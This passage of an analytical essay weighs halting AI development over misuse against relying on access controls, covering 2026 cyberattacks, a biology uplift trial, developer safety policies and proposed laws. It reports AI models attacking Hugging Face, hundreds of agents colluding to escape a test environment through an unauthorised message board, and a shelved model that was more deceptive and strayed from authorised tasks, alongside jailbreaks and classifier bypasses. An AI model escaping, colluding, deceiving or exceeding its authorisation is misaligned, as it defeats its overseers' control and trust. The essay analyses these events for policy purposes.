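The damage described so far also seems small given the number of attacks. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the NCSC's cases involved some downtime and some footholds inside networks. Stolen personal data can harm people for years, and ten days without a payroll system is a serious nuisance, but none of these accounts describes a death or a long failure of power or water supplies. Halting AI development would be a drastic response to harm of this size, particularly if organisations could have avoided most of it.

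But these weaknesses were just as preventable in 2025, and organisations had left them open. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, blames decades of "doing tech on the cheap", such as using old systems after their makers stop supporting them. Even state-backed hackers often get in through flaws that already have patches. Organisations have had advice on good practice throughout, so repeating it is unlikely to be enough.

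AI also makes moderate carelessness more dangerous. To use invented numbers again, suppose attackers used to examine 1,000 organisations a month and one in five had an exploitable weakness, which gave them 200 possible victims. If better practice cut the proportion to one in twenty while AI agents let attackers examine 10,000 organisations a month, there would be 500. Security could therefore improve a great deal while the number of possible victims more than doubled.

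Defenders can use agents too, though with more difficulty. In the September article, Martin summarises the reasoning of Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture. An attacking agent gets a clear signal when an exploit works, and a failed attempt has few consequences. A defending agent often can't tell whether it has succeeded, and it acts on systems that people are using. A faulty patch or firewall rule can stop a business just as an attack can, so a person has to approve each step.

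The NCSC is more hopeful in its annual report. It argues that defenders will keep a structural advantage because they own their systems and can monitor and change them, provided they invest in doing so. A British government project that used frontier AI on live government systems found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical. Chismon's view and the NCSC's are compatible if Chismon is describing the next year or two and the NCSC a longer period. In the terms of the earlier calculation, an extra point of capability currently seems to help attackers more than defenders, at least where defenders have been slow to fix problems they already know about.

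The FBI's notice of 5 December recommends ways to reduce that handicap. It advises organisations to let software disable a stolen password or isolate an infected machine automatically, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. It also recommends replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived ones and testing networks continuously instead of once or twice a year. A large bank can probably do all this within months, but a town council with two IT staff, whose attacker may need only three hours, probably can't.

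The argument from good practice also depends on attackers still using old weaknesses. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise the AI Security Institute has built, although the testers had planted no flaw for them to find. The NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours.

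Patching known flaws does not protect a system from an attacker who can find unknown ones. If open-weight models reach this level in four to seven months, as recent lags suggest, the attacks of mid-2027 could be much harder to prevent than those of autumn 2026. This prospect is a better argument for a halt than anything in the autumn's records, but mainly for a halt that binds everyone, which would give slow organisations time to catch up.

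### What a trial from 2025 says about biology

The records in the previous sections contain no biological attack by someone who used AI. This is only partly reassuring, because such attacks would be rare even if AI made them more likely. If they happened once every ten years on average, any two-year period would have an 82% chance of containing none. Researchers therefore need another way to measure the danger, such as uplift trials, which compare people who have AI with people who do not.

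Hong and colleagues ran a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Some participants could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. Together, the tasks resembled producing a virus from genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

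The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant either. In cell culture, for example, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI having made the novices about a quarter less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely.

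So few people in either group finished that the trial could detect only a very large effect on the main outcome. If AI had truly doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. It would have had an 80% chance of finding one only if AI had more than tripled the rate.

The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. Nearly everyone failed with or without AI, which suggests that practical skill was a bigger obstacle than access to information. The result gives little support to calls for a halt in 2025 based on the claim that chatbots could already guide a beginner through the whole process.

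The result is much weaker evidence about current models. The participants used models that are now more than a year old, and open-weight models have since caught up with the best models of that time. The trial therefore comes closer to measuring what someone can get from a free download than what Anthropic's or OpenAI's best models could offer without safeguards. It probably underestimates even the free option, because later open-weight models are stronger.

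The trial also tested novices, whereas the people in Anthropic's five biology cases were working scientists. Its results don't show whether a trained virologist would gain more or less than a novice from help with design or analysis. Virologists might gain more because they already have the practical skill that the novices lacked, or less because they already know most of what the AI would tell them.

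Developers release new models faster than trials like this can test them. Hong and colleagues ran theirs in summer 2025 and published it the following February, by which time several stronger models were out. A hacking trial with the same design would be quicker and cheaper, since participants would need computers instead of a laboratory, and researchers could repeat it with each new model. It would also let them separate the model's effect from the framework's, which they cannot do with the autumn's incident records.

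Biology also has no equivalent to the software patches that the NCSC recommends against hacking. A software company can write a patch in days and send it to millions of computers overnight. Protection against a new pathogen may require a vaccine or drug that someone has to develop, test, manufacture and distribute while the infection spreads. Governments can prepare by improving ventilation, stockpiling masks and monitoring for outbreaks, but they cannot close a city's hospitals for ten days in an epidemic, as a company might shut down its computers while restoring them from a backup.

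A mistake about biological uplift would therefore do far more harm than a similar mistake about hacking. Restricting help with virology would deprive honest researchers of some assistance if the null result holds for current models. But if developers relax because of a trial of 2025 models, and current models do give real uplift, no later improvement in defence would undo the first successful attack.

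## How companies and governments have responded so far

When people misuse a model, developers usually ban them and continue development. No developer or government is known to have stopped training new models because of misuse. Anthropic banned the accounts used in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign after detecting it. Five months after publicly disclosing the campaign, the company had a model, Mythos Preview, that it considered too good at hacking to sell to everyone.

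Decisions like these reflect what the people in charge think access controls can do, but also their other motives. AI companies make money from new models, and the US government wants to stay ahead of China, so their decisions to continue development are weak evidence that the controls work. A company's decision to hold a model back is better evidence of what it believes, because it costs the company sales.

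### Models held back in 2026

Developers and the US government went beyond bans at least five times in 2026.

| Month | Decision | Stated reason | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview only to selected partners | Its hacking abilities | General release |
| June | US government orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | National security, after a suspected jailbreak | All use of both models, for two weeks or more |
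| June | US government presses OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved users | National security | General release, until July |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training | Its own models' attack on Hugging Face, and Astra's hacking abilities | Part of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer |
| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Release |

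OpenAI's August pause is the only response so far that stopped any training. It is the closest anyone has come to halting development over misuse, because Astra's abilities would also help a criminal. But no customer had access to Astra, so no customer could have misused it.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra had even less to do with misuse. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the company dropped a release planned for October after the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Know-your-customer checks would not have fixed these problems. OpenAI continued development and released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

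The June order against Fable 5 is the strongest action a government has taken over possible misuse. It followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code. If these results are right, the order cut off a product available to hundreds of millions of people, while hackers could still get the same capabilities elsewhere.

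Anthropic had every reason to play down the jailbreak, but CAISI's researchers, who praised the replacement safeguards, also thought the ones in force when the order came were very strong. It is less clear what officials knew at the time. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. The company accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a transparent process based on technical facts.

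Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. The Commerce Department nevertheless cleared Mythos for trusted cyber defenders while Fable stayed restricted, as Constantin (2026) reports in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*. The government lifted its controls on Fable four days later. Officials seem to have trusted vetting users more than filtering requests, although defenders' need for Mythos could also explain the sequence.

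Anthropic has shown more confidence in filters. Two months after withholding Mythos Preview, it was selling Fable to everyone because it believed its new safeguards had reduced the risk to about that of models already on the market. A substitute for a halt has to reduce risk to roughly that level, but Anthropic's claim covers only what people can do with Fable, not what they will be able to do when another developer publishes an equally capable model without safeguards.

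After the dispute, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, so officials can test both before release. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to watch for them around the clock. The government gained more control over releases, but Anthropic did not promise to slow development.

### What the developers' own rules require

Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, could have required the company to stop training over a dangerous misuse capability. The policy set levels of capability and the protections each required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy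 in February 2026.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force from July has two thresholds for misuse, both about chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower threshold if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if it could replace one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new weapon, so that a team with millions of dollars could cause harm on the scale of Covid-19 or worse.

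Neither threshold triggers a halt to development. At the lower one, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, with exemptions for trusted users. It also promises continued testing for jailbreaks and security against theft of the model. At the higher one, it will extend protections of at least that strength to more kinds of request and advise governments on detecting the most worrying threats.

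That minimum is not very demanding. The AI Security Institute's automated attack has already defeated a later version of those classifiers, so a developer could meet the minimum and still fail to stop a specialist team. Anthropic also recommends a tougher standard for the whole industry. At the lower threshold, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that its model does not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, and the policy does not require the company to stop if it fails to do so.

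The policy has no threshold for hacking, although hacking was the reason Anthropic restricted Mythos. A similar restriction in future would depend on the company's judgement.

Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations, but only for models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If it is clearly ahead of every competitor, it will wait until it can argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, it will wait until its own are as good. It makes no such promise where a close rival has weak protections. As far as jailbreaks are concerned, the developers of Claude and Grok were in that situation this summer. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, and it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026).

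Anthropic says it made the change because one developer can't control the total risk. It argues that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The person who led the rewrite defends it in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if rivals did not make similar ones, but that it was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone.

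In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is no longer committed to withholding a potentially unsafe model if someone else releases one first. He asks why anyone else should make that commitment if Anthropic can't. His objection is strongest for models that might act on their own, since a second dangerous system adds a second source of danger. Anthropic's position is easier to defend for misuse, because a criminal who can already use a rival's equally capable, unguarded model gains little from Anthropic's.

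Developers could use that defence to excuse almost any release if they all pointed to one another. To limit this, the policy requires Anthropic to publish an analysis of its competitors when it relies heavily on such a comparison to justify going ahead. Its board and the trust that helps oversee the company must also approve the decision, which would otherwise need approval only from the chief executive and one other official.

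Under OpenAI's rules, reaching the "High" level only holds back a release. But the company had committed to pausing development at the "Critical" level in hacking, and it partially paused it when Astra reached that level. This is the only case in which a developer's written rule about a capability that criminals could use has contributed to a stop.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets critical capability levels for misuse in weapons, hacking and manipulation. A model that reaches one of these levels needs better protection against theft, and an internal body must approve the case for its safety before general release. Missing safeguards are therefore a reason to withhold a model, but the company can continue training.

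### Who wants to slow down, and why

On 28 July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". According to AFP's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026), they included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's head of research and Meta AI's chief scientist. The signatories said they feared that companies may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, which would not by itself stop development.

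Amodei has treated dangerous releases and the speed of development as separate problems. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the day after Fable 5's launch, he argued that the government should be able to block dangerous AI and warned that biological risks and serious risks from autonomous AI may soon follow Mythos, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September he called for slower development, arguing that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Anthropic committed unilaterally to only the first step of his plan, which gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems.

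Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not sign the July petition, but he gave a reason for slowing down that does apply to misuse. AFP quotes him saying that developers may have to pace themselves to give "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels". This applies to misuse because a hospital that hardens its network is safer from criminals as well as from stray AI agents. Altman was reacting, however, to an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models. He also said that a slowdown should not let companies shape the rules to suit themselves or look like collusion between the laboratories.

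The same attack prompted the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to do so after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

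The shutdown power would apply in a "loss-of-control scenario". According to Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, the bill defines this as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. A broad reading might cover a jailbroken model that attacks a bank on a user's instructions, since the developer didn't intend that either. But Lieu described the problem as a model that "has gone rogue and escaped its guardrails", which suggests that he was not thinking of criminal customers. A shutdown order would also stop only a particular system, so the developer could presumably keep training its successor.

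The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. The ban depends on what a system can do, so it would apply even without any misuse. In November, Casar made it a priority for the next Congress to pass a narrower ban, covering AI that builds better AI. Neither proposal is law.

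Others outside the companies also worry mainly about the models themselves. Amadori, who works for the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Alex Amadori's Shortform* that humanity will survive superintelligence only if governments worldwide restrict the development of powerful AI, not just its deployment. He dismissed Amodei's June essay for this reason.

Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants Congress to require incident reports and give independent auditors guaranteed access. In *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*, Carson (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack, describing hundreds of AI agents that worked together to escape a test environment and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. He concludes that the most dangerous models are the ones companies are still training and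 testing. Banning customers cannot make those models safer, because customers do not yet have access to them.

Misuse is therefore a minor theme in the year's main calls for a slowdown. Even if bans and classifiers stopped all misuse, most of the concerns behind those calls would remain. But a worldwide halt that governments adopted out of fear of superintelligence would also limit what criminals could get from future models.

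### Strengthening defences instead

The people most worried about misuse have generally asked for better defences. On 27 August, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft joined dozens of others in an open letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks on organisations such as hospitals and technology firms. They warned of a "limited window" to strengthen defences, CBS News reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*.

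The time to prepare for some attacks was already running out, since GLM-5.3 became free to download at the end of the same month. The signatories were right about the danger, but their own companies were also developing the next capabilities that others would try to match. A hospital would have to pay for its own preparations while the laboratories kept training new models.

On 17 November, after the autumn's wave of attacks, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs the White House task force on AI. They asked him to speed up development of defensive tools that find flaws, test repairs and block attacks, and to set security standards for autonomous agents. Greig and Smalley (2026) report in *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* that the senators also want a national contest to cut the time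 between discovering a critical flaw and protecting people from it.

The senators correctly identified patching as the bottleneck. Organisations can take weeks or months to test and install a patch across connected systems, while some intruders now need less than three hours. Hurrying can also cause problems. Clayton attributed that month's failures at banks, technology companies and airlines to large-scale patching, after which some systems did not come back as expected. If he is right, patching to defend against AI attacks caused much of the disruption that people blamed on the attacks themselves.

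On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees issued a report on Chinese open-weight models. They want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

The concern behind the proposed ban is the security of American businesses that rely on Chinese models. The ban would do little about misuse, because it would affect companies bidding for federal contracts and not criminals who run DeepSeek on rented servers. More capable American open models could give attackers a better option, unless developers removed dangerous knowledge from the models before release.

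### The argument for halting over misuse

The best argument for a halt on grounds of misuse is that controls only delay the spread of a capability. Within five months of Anthropic restricting Mythos Preview, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which came close to it on two tests of exploit-building, and nobody can recall those copies. Each new frontier model therefore shows roughly what criminals will be able to do for free within a year, however well its developer guards it. Only a decision not to build such models keeps criminals from gaining further capabilities in this way.

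None of the year's main petitions and bills relies on this argument. Altman comes closest, because he wants to give society time to harden. The proposed international agreement against superintelligence would impose a halt that has this effect, but for a different reason.

GLM-5.3 was not a copy of Mythos, and Zhipu might have reached the same level if Mythos had never existed. In that case, a halt at Anthropic would have prevented nothing. But Zhipu was also collecting answers from Claude Opus 4.6, which may have helped, so this objection to a halt is only partly convincing.

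Toner would reply that a delay is valuable if people use it to prepare. Defenders can prepare much less in advance for biological attacks than for hacking, so the argument for a halt is strongest for biology, although that is also where there is the least evidence of how much current models help attackers.

The controls on existing models also have gaps. Greig and Smalley mention a Government Accountability Office investigation in the spring in which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all provided plans for terrorist attacks. The plans may have been no better than what someone could find with a search engine. But people who want to rely on controls can't assume the most-used chatbots already refuse the most obviously dangerous requests.

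### The argument for relying on controls

The case against a halt is strongest if only some developers would stop. Attackers would still have Artex and the Chinese models they already run, while defenders would lose the next generation of tools for finding and repairing flaws. Developers in China could keep publishing open-weight models, catch up with the last American ones, and then surpass them.

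Anthropic has warned about pausing alone, and President Trump rejects a slowdown because of competition with China. His reason applies whether or not access controls work. TechRadar quotes him saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". China's foreign ministry dismissed the September calls as "fearmongering". John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that restrictions by single companies or countries will struggle to hold until both governments and the main laboratories join the same talks. He compared this to the nuclear arms race, in which rivals eventually had to discuss limits.

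Anthropic's complaints about distillation weaken its version of the argument. If copying Claude helps Chinese laboratories a great deal, a pause at the frontier would slow them too, so Anthropic can't easily claim both that distillation is a serious threat and that its rivals would advance just as fast without Claude to copy.

When one company imposes strict controls, determined people mostly go elsewhere, as happened with the chikungunya platform. They would mostly do the same if one company paused development. The objection that a halt would have to bind everyone, including less careful rivals, therefore also applies to controls that bind only careful developers.

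The loss to defenders is real but may be smaller than it appears, because slow repairs hold them back more than slow discovery does. A model that could write and safely test repairs would help, but a halt might delay such a model.

The hardest objection to a halt is still that it would need China's agreement. Amodei wants a slowdown but also writes that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. An American government that shared both views would stop only if it could verify that Chinese laboratories had stopped too. American companies can introduce controls on their own models at once, without China's agreement, but they can't impose them on models that others publish.
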